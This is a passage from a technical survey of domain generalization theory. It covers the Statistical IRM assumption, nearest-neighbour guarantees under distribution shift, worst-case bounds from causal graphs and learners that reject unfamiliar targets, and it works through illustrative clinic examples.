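*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* asks which conditions a learner can protect when it has only a few training domains. In its model, causal features z_c determine the distribution of the label, and other features z_e merely correlate with it. The input is a mixture of both and some noise. The goal is a predictor that is optimal in every possible domain. The framework makes two assumptions:

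- *Label-identifiability*: if two values of z_c can produce the same input, they give the same label probabilities. A blurred picture that could show either a cow or a camel would violate this.
- *Causal support*: the training domains together cover every value of z_c. This is the support overlap of Ahuja and colleagues.

It then gives two necessary conditions for reaching the goal. The predictor must be optimal in every training domain, and its feature map must retain all the input's information about the invariant features. A classifier on top of the map cannot restore information that the map discards.

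A predictor that is optimal in every training domain is also optimal in every other domain if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The feature map is itself invariant, so that its output depends only on z_c.
- The training domains cover every combination of z_c and z_e.
- The predictor remains optimal when the training inputs undergo any transformation that leaves the invariant features unchanged.

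With few domains, the training data aren't enough to verify any of the three. Checking whether a map ignores z_e requires data in which z_e varies independently of z_c. The data also don't show which combinations are missing or which transformations are harmless. For example, changing an object's colour usually preserves its label, but not if the object is a traffic light. All three problems occur in Case C.

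Methods therefore encourage these conditions without being able to check them, and the paper argues that this can violate a necessary condition. For example, forcing features to have the same distribution in every domain causes errors when class proportions differ between domains. Data augmentation, such as cropping an image, can destroy the features that determine the label. An information bottleneck can discard z_c and keep a simpler spurious feature. The paper recommends combining several representations, which together are more likely to retain z_c, and reports benchmark gains for a method based on its argument.

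The first necessary condition depends on the goal, which weakens the argument. In the original coloured-digits experiment, colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training domains, but is misleading in the test domain. The digit rule isn't optimal in either training domain, but it generalises. The framework excludes this case by assuming that z_c is fully informative. When z_c is not fully informative, a learner required to be optimal in every training domain would have to reject the invariant predictor.

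The second condition is too strong if it requires the map to keep every detail of z_c. In Case A, a map that records only whether the marker exceeds 2 discards the marker's exact level but still allows perfect classification. The map only needs to keep the information that affects the label. This weaker condition is correct, but it comes close to restating that a good classifier on top of the map exists.

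The objection to matching feature distributions doesn't apply directly to methods that match features within each class, because these allow the overall distributions to differ. But such methods can discard useful features, as in the earlier example of ISR-Mean and the blood marker.

The paper states that the bottleneck helps only if the training domains are sufficiently diverse, meaning that they cover every combination of z_c and z_e. But ERM already succeeds under that condition, and Ahuja and colleagues prove that the bottleneck can succeed without it. According to the paper's corollary, the simplest map that is optimal on the training domains loses information about z_c unless one of the three sufficient conditions holds. The proof of the "unless" part concludes that a map that loses none of this information is invariant, which is already the first of the three conditions, so the corollary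 doesn't help to predict when a bottleneck will fail.

The argument also doesn't explain IRM's failures. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* notes that IRM's constraint is consistent with the first necessary condition and doesn't conflict with the second. With fully informative features, IRM fails because the predictors that use z_e satisfy its constraint as well as the one that ignores z_e does.

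## What does the Statistical IRM assumption require of a feature map?

Invariance does not constrain feature values that occur only in the target, and such values caused several of the failures above. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore add a condition on where the target's features may lie. Under their *Statistical IRM assumption*, which concerns one source S and one target T, Φ contains at least one map with three properties. If the learner knows such a map, the target risk of nearest-neighbour classification with source data approaches the target's Bayes risk. The assumption dates from 2024. The version they published in February 2026, at the conference Algorithmic Learning Theory, puts more emphasis on how it reduces the need for labelled target data.

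### Two margins

The inputs and the features each form a compact metric space, so any two points have a distance between them. (A region of ordinary D-dimensional space is compact if it is closed and bounded.) There are finitely many labels, and every map in Φ is continuous.

A distribution is *(ρ, Δ)-separated*, for positive ρ and Δ, if its support splits into one region per label such that

- throughout the region of label y, the probability of y exceeds that of every other label by more than Δ
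- the smallest distance between the regions of two different labels is ρ.

We call ρ the distance margin and Δ the label margin. In Case A, the source regions of the two classes are 2 apart, so ρ = 2. The labels there are certain, so Δ can be any number below 1. If 30% of the patients in each region had the opposite diagnosis, the two label probabilities would be 0.7 and 0.3, so Δ could be any number below 0.4.

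Separation allows noisy labels but no borderline cases. Every patient in the support must have a clear best diagnosis, and patients with different best diagnoses can't be arbitrarily similar.

### The three properties

Let φ(S) be the distribution of (φ(x), y) when (x, y) is drawn from S, and let ρ_φ be its distance margin. Let g_S and g_T be the Bayes classifiers of the source and target.

A map φ is *source-preserving* if φ(S) is separated and

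R*(φ(S)) = R*(S).

The assumption requires that the best classifier that uses only the features does as well on the source as the best classifier that uses the full input, and that the classes are still some distance apart in feature space. The second requirement doesn't follow from the first. For example, a map that sends the two classes to the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] keeps the Bayes risk but leaves no gap between them.

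A map φ is *contracting* if φ(S) is separated and, for every point z in the support of φ(T), there is a point z′ in the support of φ(S) with

d(z, z′) < ρ_φ/Λ,

where Λ > 2 is a constant. Every target point must therefore land close to the source, and the margin sets the scale for "close".

A map φ is *Bayes-unifying* if, for every x in the support of S and every x′ in the support of T,

d(φ(x), φ(x′)) < ρ_φ/2 implies g_S(x) = g_T(x′).

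So a source patient and a target patient whose features differ by less than half the margin must have the same best diagnosis.

A map with all three properties *realises* the assumption. Such a map may discard much of the information in its input. In Case A, for example, a map that records only whether the blood marker exceeds 2 has all three properties. A map that realises the assumption needn't preserve the label probabilities either. If some source patients are ill with probability 80% and others with 95%, the map may merge the two groups, because "ill" is the best prediction for both.

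### Checking Cases A, B and C

Take Λ = 4. In these cases, whenever "keep x1" or "keep x2" is source-preserving, it maps the classes to [0, 1] and [3, 4], so the margin is 2. Target points must then lie within 0.5 of the source, and Bayes-unification applies to pairs less than 1 apart.

The map "keep x2" has all three properties in every case. The target's x2 values fill the same two intervals as the source's, so the distance to the source is zero, and the same interval belongs to the same class in both. The map "keep x1" fails in three different ways:

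- In Case A, it sends both source classes to [0, 1]. The Bayes risk rises from 0 to 1/2, and there is no margin.
- In Case B, it separates the source classes perfectly. But the target's x1 values lie between 8 and 9, and the nearest source value is 4, so every target point is at least 4 away.
- In Case C, the target's x1 values coincide with the source's. A target patient with x1 = 3.5 is healthy, though, while a source patient with x1 = 3.5 is ill.

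| Case | Map | Source-preserving | Contracting | Bayes-unifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | keep x1 | no | no | no margin to apply |
| A | keep x2 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | keep x1 | yes | no | yes, but only because no pair is close enough |
| B | keep x2 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | keep x1 | yes | yes | no |
| C | keep x2 | yes | yes | yes |

The entry for "keep x1" in Case B shows why Bayes-unification is a weak requirement without contraction. A map that sends the target far from the source satisfies Bayes-unification automatically.

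All three cases meet the Statistical IRM assumption because the feature map "keep x2" satisfies it in each. Case C′ also meets it, but with "keep x1", because "keep x2" is not Bayes-unifying there. The assumption does not provide a way to find such a map.

### What changes from IRM

Both assumptions require a feature space in which a single rule works for every distribution. Under the Statistical IRM assumption, one such rule gives each point the label of the nearest source region, and this rule is Bayes-optimal on both S and T.

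Arjovsky and colleagues' definition does not require contraction. By that definition, "keep x1" in Case B elicits an invariant predictor across source and target because no x1 value occurs in both, even though no rule based on x1 does better than guessing on the target. Contraction also suits the nearest-neighbour classifier. A threshold rule extends to any value of x2, but nearest neighbours is a local method, and source examples far from a patient are weak evidence about that patient. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, makes the same point about estimating averages over a target from the nearest source examples. If those examples are all far away, they generally carry no useful information about a smooth function, so his estimator ignores examples beyond a cut-off radius.

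Contraction is a somewhat looser requirement than the support overlap that Ahuja and colleagues require for their invariant features. If every marker reading at the target clinic in Case B were 0.4 too high, the target's x2 values would run from 0.4 to 1.4 and from 3.4 to 4.4. Some of these values never occur in the source, but all are within 0.5 of one that does.

The Statistical IRM assumption relates one source domain to one target domain, so a learner no longer needs several training domains. However, a learner with only one source can't find spurious features by comparing domains.

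For squared loss, IRM requires the average label given the features to be the same in every domain, while Bayes-unification requires only the best label to be the same. If 70% of source patients with a given marker level are ill and 90% of such target patients are, IRM's condition fails, but Bayes-unification holds because "ill" is the best label in both domains.

The other difference makes the assumption stricter, because a realising map must keep everything that helps prediction on the source, whereas IRM can trade source accuracy for invariance. The coloured-digits experiment therefore falls outside the Statistical IRM assumption, whatever maps Φ contains. The best label for an image always matches its colour in the training domains and never does in the test domain. Any map sends the same image to the same point in both domains, so no source-preserving map can be Bayes-unifying. The assumption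 allows for spurious features only if the best source accuracy is achievable without them.

### The theorem for a known map

Suppose φ realises the assumption. Draw n labelled examples from S, apply φ to them, and classify new points by their k nearest neighbours in feature space. Let k grow faster than log n but more slowly than n. Then for every ε > 0 and δ > 0 there is an N such that, for every n ≥ N, with probability at least 1 − δ,

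R(k-NN on φ, T) ≤ R*(T) + ε.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this the Statistical IRM theorem. It covers test points from a different distribution, which may share no inputs with the source. Ordinary convergence results for nearest neighbours concern test points from the training distribution. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014) proves such results for general metric spaces.

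The proof shows that the k nearest neighbours of a single target point x will probably vote for x's best label. For example, with "keep x2" in Case B and Λ = 4, Δ is 0.4 if 30% of patients in each region have the opposite diagnosis.

First, contraction supplies a point x′ in the source support at distance less than ρ_φ/Λ from x in feature space. This leaves some slack before the distance reaches half the margin:

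r = ρ_φ/2 − ρ_φ/Λ = ρ_φ(1/2 − 1/Λ).

In the example, x′ is less than 0.5 from x and r is 0.5, so by the triangle inequality, any source point within r of x′ is less than ρ_φ/2 from x.

All source points that close to x belong to one class region. If two of them belonged to different regions, they would be less than ρ_φ/2 + ρ_φ/2 = ρ_φ apart, which contradicts the margin. Call that region's label y. Because φ is Bayes-unifying, y is also the best label for x on the target.

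The learner also has to collect enough source examples there. Let p be the smallest source probability of any ball of radius r in feature space centred on a point of the source support. In the example, p = 0.25, because the ball of radius 0.5 around x2 = 0 contains the patients with x2 between 0 and 0.5, who make up a quarter of the source.

The proof requires p to be positive, which compactness ensures. Each ball around a support point has positive probability, but infinitely many such probabilities could come arbitrarily close to zero. Since Φ is compact and its maps are continuous, there is a radius s such that inputs within s of each other have features within r of each other under every map in Φ. Finitely many balls of radius s/2 around support points cover the source support, and each has positive probability. Every ball of radius s around a support point contains at least one of them,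 so p is at least the smallest of their probabilities. Without compactness this bound can fail, and *Classification with the nearest neighbor rule in general finite dimensional spaces* (2014) proves that uniform rates for nearest neighbours then require an assumption about the tails of the distribution.

On average, at least np of the n source examples fall within r of x′. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, the probability that fewer than np/2 do is at most exp(−np²/2). Since k grows more slowly than n, np/2 eventually exceeds k. From then on, if at least np/2 examples fall within r of x′, the k nearest neighbours of x are all less than ρ_φ/2 away, so they all come from the region of y.

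Each neighbour has label y with a probability that exceeds any other label's by more than Δ, so y's expected lead over each other label is more than Δk votes among the k neighbours. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that y fails to get more votes than a given other label is at most exp(−Δ²k/2). Because k grows faster than log n, this bound eventually drops below any power of 1/n.

For large n, the total probability of a wrong vote at x is at most 1/n⁴. The expected share of target points with a wrong vote is therefore at most 1/n⁴, so by Markov's inequality this share is at most 1/n² with probability at least 1 − 1/n². The classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier of T on all other target points, so with at least the same probability its risk is within 1/n² of R*(T).

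In the example, suppose we have n = 5,625 source examples and use k = √n = 75. The vote then fails with probability at most exp(−0.08 × 75), or about 0.0025. The chance of too few nearby examples is negligible, since np/2 is about 700. The probability that more than 5% of target patients get a wrong vote is therefore at most 0.0025/0.05 = 5%. So 5,625 source examples guarantee an excess target risk of at most 5% with about 95% probability.

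N depends on the source, the map and Λ, but not on the target. The same N therefore works for every target on which the map is contracting and Bayes-unifying, however noisy that target's labels are.

The paper also assumes that any set with positive probability contains a ball with positive probability. Taken literally, this excludes even the uniform distribution on [0, 1], because the set of irrational numbers in that interval has probability 1 but contains no ball. The proof above doesn't need this assumption.

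### Why Λ must exceed 2

The theorem is false for Λ below 2. For example, with Λ = 1.5 and a margin of 2, target points may lie up to 1.33 from the source. A target patient with x2 = 5.2 is 1.2 away from the nearest source patient, who has x2 = 4 and is ill. Bayes-unification covers only distances below 1, so the target patient could be healthy. Nearest neighbours would still predict "ill", however much data it had.

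At Λ = 2, the slack r is zero. Contraction would allow a healthy target patient with x2 = 1.99, who is 0.99 from the nearest healthy source patient and 1.01 from the nearest ill one. The only healthy source patients closer to the target patient than every ill one are those with x2 between 0.98 and 1, who make up 1% of the source. This share shrinks to zero as the target patient's x2 approaches 2, so no single sample size works for all such patients.

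For one fixed map and target, if every target point is strictly closer than half the margin, some Λ slightly above 2 works. The target support is compact, so it has a farthest point, and that point is also strictly closer than half the margin. Setting Λ in advance matters because it reserves the same fraction of the margin as slack for every map and target.

### How realistic are the margins?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider their margin conditions true in most practical cases, since classification is rarely ambiguous. Image benchmarks give this some support. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training images of different classes were at least 0.21 apart. In SVHN, a set of house-number images,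 the smallest such distance was 0.094 after three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257 were removed. The paper notes that these distances are between sampled images, and that the true supports may be closer together.

The theorem needs the margin in feature space, where there is less evidence for it. *OCCAM* (2024) examined the features that three image networks compute for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and found that images of different classes are typically a non-zero distance apart. But any finite set of distinct points has a positive minimum distance, so the size of that distance is what matters.

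Medical measurements may have no margin. If blood pressure takes every value between 90 and 200 among the source patients and the best diagnosis changes at 140, then patients with different best diagnoses can have arbitrarily close blood pressures. The Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues has no margin either, since both classes have positive density everywhere.

Even a clear margin may be of little practical use. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, point out that separated classes don't ensure that a test image lies near training images of its own class. In CIFAR-10, test images were at least 0.22 from training images of other classes, but distances within a class reached 1.0, the largest possible. Classifying each test image by its single nearest training image gave error rates of about 21% on handwritten digits and 82% on CIFAR-10. (The table labels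 these figures as accuracy, but the text treats them as error rates.)

Here source and target were the same distribution, so contraction held trivially without any feature map. The likely problem is the probability p, which was 0.25 for a single feature in the example above. Suppose instead that the map keeps 20 such features, each class is uniform on a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any feature. A ball of radius 0.5 around a corner then contains about one in two million source patients. The theorem still holds, but N is far larger than the size of most datasets. A useful feature map must therefore also leave few enough dimensions for the source examples to fill the space.

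### Every point of the target support

If even one target patient in a million has marker readings far outside the source range, the map isn't contracting and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not apply if the best diagnosis for even one rare kind of patient differs between the two hospitals.

The proof needs less than the full assumption, because it treats each target point separately. If the two conditions fail for 1% of target patients, the proof still works for the other 99%. The excess risk grows by at most one percentage point, but the proof no longer guarantees convergence to the Bayes risk.

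*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) builds such averages into its conditions from the start. It bounds a classifier's target risk by its source error and two other terms. One measures how much of the target falls where the source is sparse in feature space, and the other measures how much information the feature map destroys. These terms correspond roughly to contraction and source preservation, but they can be small without being zero.

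Zamolodtchikov (2026) studies nearest-neighbour regression in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*. The paper's *transfer function* is the average of p(x)^(−γ) over target inputs x, where p(x) is now the source density. It is large if much of the target lies where source examples are rare. Let γ* be the largest γ up to which this average is finite. For a Lipschitz function of d inputs (one whose slope is bounded), training on only n source examples gives a squared error on the target that falls roughly as n^(−γ*) or n^(−2/(2+d)), whichever is slower.

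For example, suppose the source density is e^(−x) and the target density is ½e^(−x/2), both for x ≥ 0, so the target has a heavier tail. Then γ* = 1/2, and the error falls roughly as n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−2/3) if the two densities were the same. The proof of the Statistical IRM theorem doesn't cover this problem, because the support is unbounded and there is no smallest probability p. Viel uses similar averages and finds that the target's tail may be heavier than the source's as long as it is less than twice as heavy, though his estimator also needs unlabelled target inputs.

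These averages can't simply replace contraction. The transfer function is infinite whenever a positive share of the target lies where the source density is zero, as in the example of the clinic whose readings are 0.4 too high. Contraction permits such a gap because a margin separates the classes. Regression has no margin, and the label can change in any gap between the source examples.

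## What can be done when source data do not identify the feature map?

Source data show which maps in Φ are source-preserving, but not which of those are contracting or Bayes-unifying. This doesn't matter if every source-preserving map realises the Statistical IRM assumption, but in Cases B and C "keep x1" and "keep x2" are both source-preserving and only "keep x2" works on the target. In such cases, the learner needs target data or has to settle for something weaker than low target risk, such as a bound on the worst possible risk or permission to abstain.

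### Unlabelled target data

Contraction depends on where the target's features lie, not on their labels, so it can be tested with unlabelled target examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, with large enough samples of unlabelled target data and labelled source data, the excess target risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The result assumes that every map that is both source-preserving and contracting is also Bayes-unifying, and that Φ has a finite *distance dimension*, which is the VC dimension of the comparisons "is this pair of points farther apart than that pair?" that its maps induce.

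Their learning rule uses separate parts of the source data for each step:

1. For each map, run nearest-neighbour classification in feature space and measure its error on held-out source examples. Keep the maps whose error is within about n^(−1/3) of the lowest.
2. For each remaining map, estimate the source margin ρ as the smallest distance between paired source examples with different predicted labels.
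3. Estimate β, the largest distance from a target point to the source. To do this, find the distance from each of about √n target points to the nearest of about √n source examples, and take the largest of these distances.
4. Choose the map with the highest score ρ − Λβ, and classify by nearest neighbours under that map.

A positive score means that the map is contracting. In Case B with Λ = 4, "keep x1" scores 2 − 4 × 5 = −18, because the farthest target patient is 5 units from the source, and "keep x2" scores 2 − 0 = 2. Data from any one target patient would be enough to rule out "keep x1", since every target patient is too far from the source.

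In Case C, both maps are contracting and score 2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no other learner can do better in such situations. Suppose the Statistical IRM assumption holds, but some source-preserving and contracting map isn't Bayes-unifying. Then for every learner, one can relabel the target so that the assumption still holds and, with a fixed positive probability, the learner keeps a fixed positive excess risk however much data it has.

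The proof gives each target point the label of its nearest source region, once under the good map and once under the bad one, then applies the two-target argument to the two labellings. In Case C, these labellings give Cases C and C′.

In Case C, unlabelled target data at least show that the two remaining maps lead to different predictions for every patient at the target clinic, which source data could not show.

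### A few labelled target examples

With some target labels, the learner can test each map directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use only source data to build one nearest-neighbour classifier per map, then return the classifier that makes the fewest errors on m labelled target examples. Their guarantee for this method requires the Statistical IRM assumption but no condition on the other maps in Φ.

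In Case C, one target label is enough to choose between the two maps if there is no noise. If a target patient at (3.5, 0.5) is healthy, the right map is "keep x2" rather than "keep x1". If 30% of the patients in each region had the opposite diagnosis, a single label would lead to the wrong map 30% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 38 labels would then be enough to select the right one with at least 95% probability.

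For a general class Φ with distance dimension ∂, the sufficient number of target labels is of order

(∂ · log(n + ∂) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The number of source examples n appears because the predictions depend on comparisons like which of two source examples is nearer to a target point. For v target points there are about vn²/2 such comparisons, and the maps in Φ can produce at most roughly (vn²/2)^∂ different sets of results. More source data gives the learner more classifiers to choose between, but the effect is only logarithmic.

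Suppose the maps select 5 out of 100 lab results, which gives a distance dimension of at most 33. With 100,000 source examples, ε = 0.1, 95% confidence and all constants set to 1, the formula gives about 38,300 labels. This shows only how the bound scales, since the theorem leaves the constants unspecified. For this class we can instead count the maps. There are about 75 million, so Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound shows that about 4,400 labels are enough to find a classifier within 0.1 of the best one.

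Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare their bound with non-parametric classification from target data alone, where under a standard noise condition the error falls no faster than about m^(−1/(1+D)) in D dimensions. For D = 100, an error of 0.1 would take 10^101 labels, again with constants of 1. Their bound requires far fewer, but part of that reduction comes from knowing Φ and not from the source data. A target-only learner that knew which five lab results matter would need about a million labels, because the rate would then be the one for D = 5.

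### Correcting a source predictor in a few directions

Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, obtain a similar reduction in the number of target labels needed for linear regression under a structural equation model. They assume that the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. With d inputs and m labelled target examples, no method that uses only target data can guarantee an excess squared error below the order of d/m, even if it also has unlabelled target examples. If source and target differ in only r dimensions, enough source data can reduce this to r/m, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and r = 5, the learner needs about a twentieth of the labels.

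The method depends on what changes between source and target:

- **An additive shift.** A hidden factor with r dimensions affects both the inputs and the label in the target. The learner finds the affected directions by comparing the covariances of source and target inputs, which requires unlabelled target data. It fits a source predictor that ignores these directions and then uses the target labels to correct it.
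- **Connections between inputs.** The connections of r inputs to the others change. The best source and target coefficients then differ in only r places, so the learner looks for a correction with few non-zero entries. It needs no unlabelled target data.
- **Effects of the label.** The label affects the inputs differently in the target, but only in directions in which its effect also varies between the source domains. The learner needs at least r + 1 source domains. It starts from features whose average given the label is the same in all of them, and corrects the rest. Unlabelled target data are optional.

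If the type of change is unknown, the learner can try all three methods and choose among the results using held-out target labels. The number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

Ha and Chen tested this in simulations with 100 inputs, 100 target labels for training and 100 for validation. The table gives the excess squared error on the target, averaged over 20 trials.

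| Method | Additive shift, r = 5 | Connections, r = 5 | Effects of the label, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on one source | 53.6 | 1.82 | 17.3 |
| IRM | 63.1 | 2.67 | 1.44 |
| Correction designed for this change | 0.28 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Correction chosen by validation | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.13 |

Using the wrong correction can lead to large errors. The method designed for changes in the label's effects had an error of 54.6 under the additive shift. Regression on the target labels alone had errors above 1,000 in all three columns, but it is a weak baseline because ordinary least squares is extremely unstable when it fits 100 coefficients to 100 examples. A regularised regression would have been a fairer comparison.

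Ha and Chen leave out models in which the inputs cause the label, because in those models unlabelled target data show how often each input occurs but nothing about its label. Unlabelled data helped in Case B for a reason that doesn't depend on the causal direction. Under the Statistical IRM assumption, a good map must bring the target close to the source, so the location of the target inputs is evidence about the map.

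### A bound on the worst case

Without any target data, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a causal graph to find how badly a given classifier might do on the target. The user draws arrows from causes to effects and marks each variable whose mechanism (its structural equation, including the noise) may differ between a source domain and the target. Unmarked mechanisms must be the same in the target as in that source domain, while marked ones can be anything. The worst-case risk is the classifier's highest risk on any target consistent with the graph and the source data.

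In Case C, suppose the label causes both readings and the user marks only x1. The relation between the label and x2 then carries over to the target, so the rule "class 1 if x2 > 2" has a worst-case risk of 0, while the corresponding rule for x1 has a worst-case risk of 1. In Case C′ the user would have to mark x2 instead. If the user marks both, no rule has a worst-case risk below 1/2. The graph supplies the information that the source data lack, so the bound is wrong if the graph is wrong.

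When all variables have finitely many values, the worst-case risk is the solution of an optimisation problem. Suppose X and Y are binary, X causes Y, and hidden factors may influence both. However complicated those factors are, in each case Y follows one of four rules: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. A model of a domain is then a probability distribution over the eight combinations of a value for X and a rule for Y. The source data and the unmarked mechanisms impose linear constraints on these probabilities, and the risk is also linear in them, so finding the worst case is a linear programme. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that such bounds are tight, so no smaller bound follows from the same graph and data.

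For images, they represent the mechanisms as neural networks and search for the worst target by gradient descent. A search that stops before reaching the true maximum gives a risk that is too low, so its result is a guarantee only if it has found that maximum. The search seems to have stopped early in their two-variable example, where the target shares Y's mechanism with one source and X's mechanism with the other. They report a worst-case risk of 0.18 for the rule "predict the opposite of X", but the linear programme has a feasible solution with a risk of 0.96. In the first source, X = 1 and Y = 0 in 72% of cases, and the data are consistent with Y being 0 in those cases whatever X is. In the target, X is 0 in 86% of cases, so the rule mostly predicts 1 when Y is 0.

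This problem doesn't affect bad news, since any target that the search finds is a possible one. On the coloured digits, with colour as the marked variable, the search found targets with these risks:

| Classifier | Worst risk found |
|---|---|
| ERM | about 0.95 |
| Group DRO (minimises the loss in the worst training domain) | 0.90 |
| IRM | 0.65 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| Classifier trained on greyscale images | 0.25 |

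In the original experiment, IRM's error was about 33% on a test domain that reversed the colours in one particular way. The search for the worst target instead allows any relation between colour and label. IRM reduced the network's reliance on colour but did not remove it, and on the worst target the network does worse than guessing.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the search to train a classifier. They find the worst target for the current classifier, generate data from that target, and retrain the classifier to minimise its highest risk over all the data generated so far. On the coloured digits, the first generated dataset linked green to class 1 and the next linked red to class 1. A classifier trained on both learned to ignore colour and reached a worst-case risk of about 0.25, the best possible. They point out that this isn't a fair comparison with IRM, which wasn't given a graph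 showing that colour was unreliable.

The graph can also help identify features that predict the label better than its causes do. In another of their examples, a predictor that uses only causes has a risk of 20% in each of the two sources and in the target. A predictor that uses an effect of the label has risks of 3% and 5% in the sources and 4% in the target.

### Rejecting the whole target

A learner that may refuse to answer can give a guarantee without knowing how the inputs will shift. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a classifier. They assume that one rule in the hypothesis class labels both distributions without error, and they require two properties, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

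- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target risk of at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts.

Soundness must hold for every distribution of target inputs. A learner that always rejects would be sound, and completeness excludes it.

A learner can decide whether to accept a target domain by counting the target inputs in the *disagreement region*, where rules that fit the source give different labels. With axis-aligned thresholds and unlimited source data, all rules that fit the source agree on every target patient in Case A, so the learner can accept even though the source and target supports are disjoint. The rules disagree on half the target patients in Case B and on all of them in Case C, so it rejects both. The learner that scored the maps solved Case B by assuming contraction. Without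 that assumption, the x1 rule could be correct, in which case every target patient would be ill.

Another test compares source and target moments, the averages of products of inputs. If all moments up to degree k are close, the learner accepts and uses a polynomial that fits the source labels. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average is nearly the same on source and target. The method also requires polynomials that closely bound the true rule from above and below.

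A discrepancy bound would also give a sound test, in which the learner accepts whenever the estimated discrepancy is small. But all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time, even for *half-spaces* (classes with a flat boundary). Klivans and colleagues combine their two tests to learn half-spaces from Gaussian source inputs in time d^O(log(1/ε)), where d is the number of inputs. For convex sets, they prove that every such learner needs time exponential in d, although ordinary learning takes time exponential only in about √d.

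If no rule fits both distributions perfectly, the guarantee weakens to a target risk of at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Here λ is the term of the discrepancy bound that depends on target labels. Klivans and colleagues prove that the guarantee's dependence on λ is unavoidable.

Completeness is also a weak guarantee, because it lets the learner reject a target that differs only slightly from the source. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) develops tests that also accept when the two distributions are moderately close.

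### Rejecting individual inputs

Instead of rejecting a whole clinic, a learner could decline to diagnose some of its patients. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner return a classifier h and a set A of inputs that it is willing to classify. If f is the true rule, they require that

Pr_S[x not in A] + Pr_T[x in A and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

The learner must therefore accept nearly all source inputs and misclassify few of the target inputs that it accepts. It may reject any number of target inputs, because all of them may be unfamiliar. The rejection rate on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is 1 if their supports are disjoint.

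The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier h on the source. It then searches the same class for another classifier that agrees with h on the source but disagrees with it on many of the accepted target inputs. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search and rejection until it finds no more such classifiers. In Case B, the x1 and x2 rules both classify target patients with a high x2 as ill, but disagree on the rest. Rejectron therefore diagnoses the ill half correctly and rejects the healthy half. It rejects everyone in Case C and no one in Case A.

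For a class of VC dimension d, with n source and n target examples, ε is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d = 10 and ε = 0.05 require about 4,000 examples from each distribution, compared with about 200 for ordinary learning when a perfect classifier exists. The guarantee also weakens more than usual when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule errs on a share η of both distributions, no learner can guarantee an ε below the order of √η, which is about 10% when η is 1%.

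In one test, the training data were lower-case handwritten letters, and the test set also included capitals. A variant of the algorithm rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on the letters it accepted. The paper warns against using the method where it would mainly reject people from groups that are rare in the training data.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an efficient way to convert any learner that accepts or rejects whole targets, and works for every source distribution, into one that accepts or rejects individual inputs. Rejecting individual inputs is computationally intractable for half-spaces if the learner must work for every source distribution, so rejecting whole targets is too. An efficient algorithm for half-spaces therefore needs some restriction on the source, such as the Gaussian assumption of Klivans and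 colleagues.

### What each response needs

The table compares the responses on Cases B and C. For the causal graph, we assume that the user has correctly marked only x1. For the two kinds of rejection, the hypothesis class consists of axis-aligned thresholds.

| Response | Target data | Main assumption | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test contraction | inputs | every source-preserving, contracting map is Bayes-unifying | chooses x2 | assumption fails |
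| Choose the map by target error | inputs with labels | some map in Φ realises the Statistical IRM assumption | chooses x2 | chooses x2 |
| Bound the worst case | none | the causal graph and its marks are correct | x2 rule has worst-case risk 0 | x2 rule has worst-case risk 0 |
| Reject whole targets | inputs | one rule in the class fits source and target | rejects | rejects |
| Reject individual inputs | inputs | one rule in the class fits source and target | diagnoses the ill half | rejects everyone |

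Target inputs can refute some of these assumptions. For example, if no source-preserving map has a positive score ρ − Λβ, then Φ contains no map that realises the Statistical IRM assumption. Checking an assumption about the target's labels requires a small number of target labels. Suppose a clinic diagnoses 59 randomly chosen new patients and the classifier is right about all of them. A classifier with a risk of 5% or more would pass this test with probability at most 0.95^59, which is just under 5%, whatever the relation between source and target.

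## How many randomly drawn training domains suffice for a new one?

A guarantee needs some assumption relating the target to the source, but that assumption can be about how the learner obtained its domains rather than about features, causes or supports. Suppose the training hospitals and the target hospital are all drawn at random from one population. If a classifier works at 100 training hospitals, it probably works at most others in the population too, whatever makes hospitals differ.

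### A population of domains

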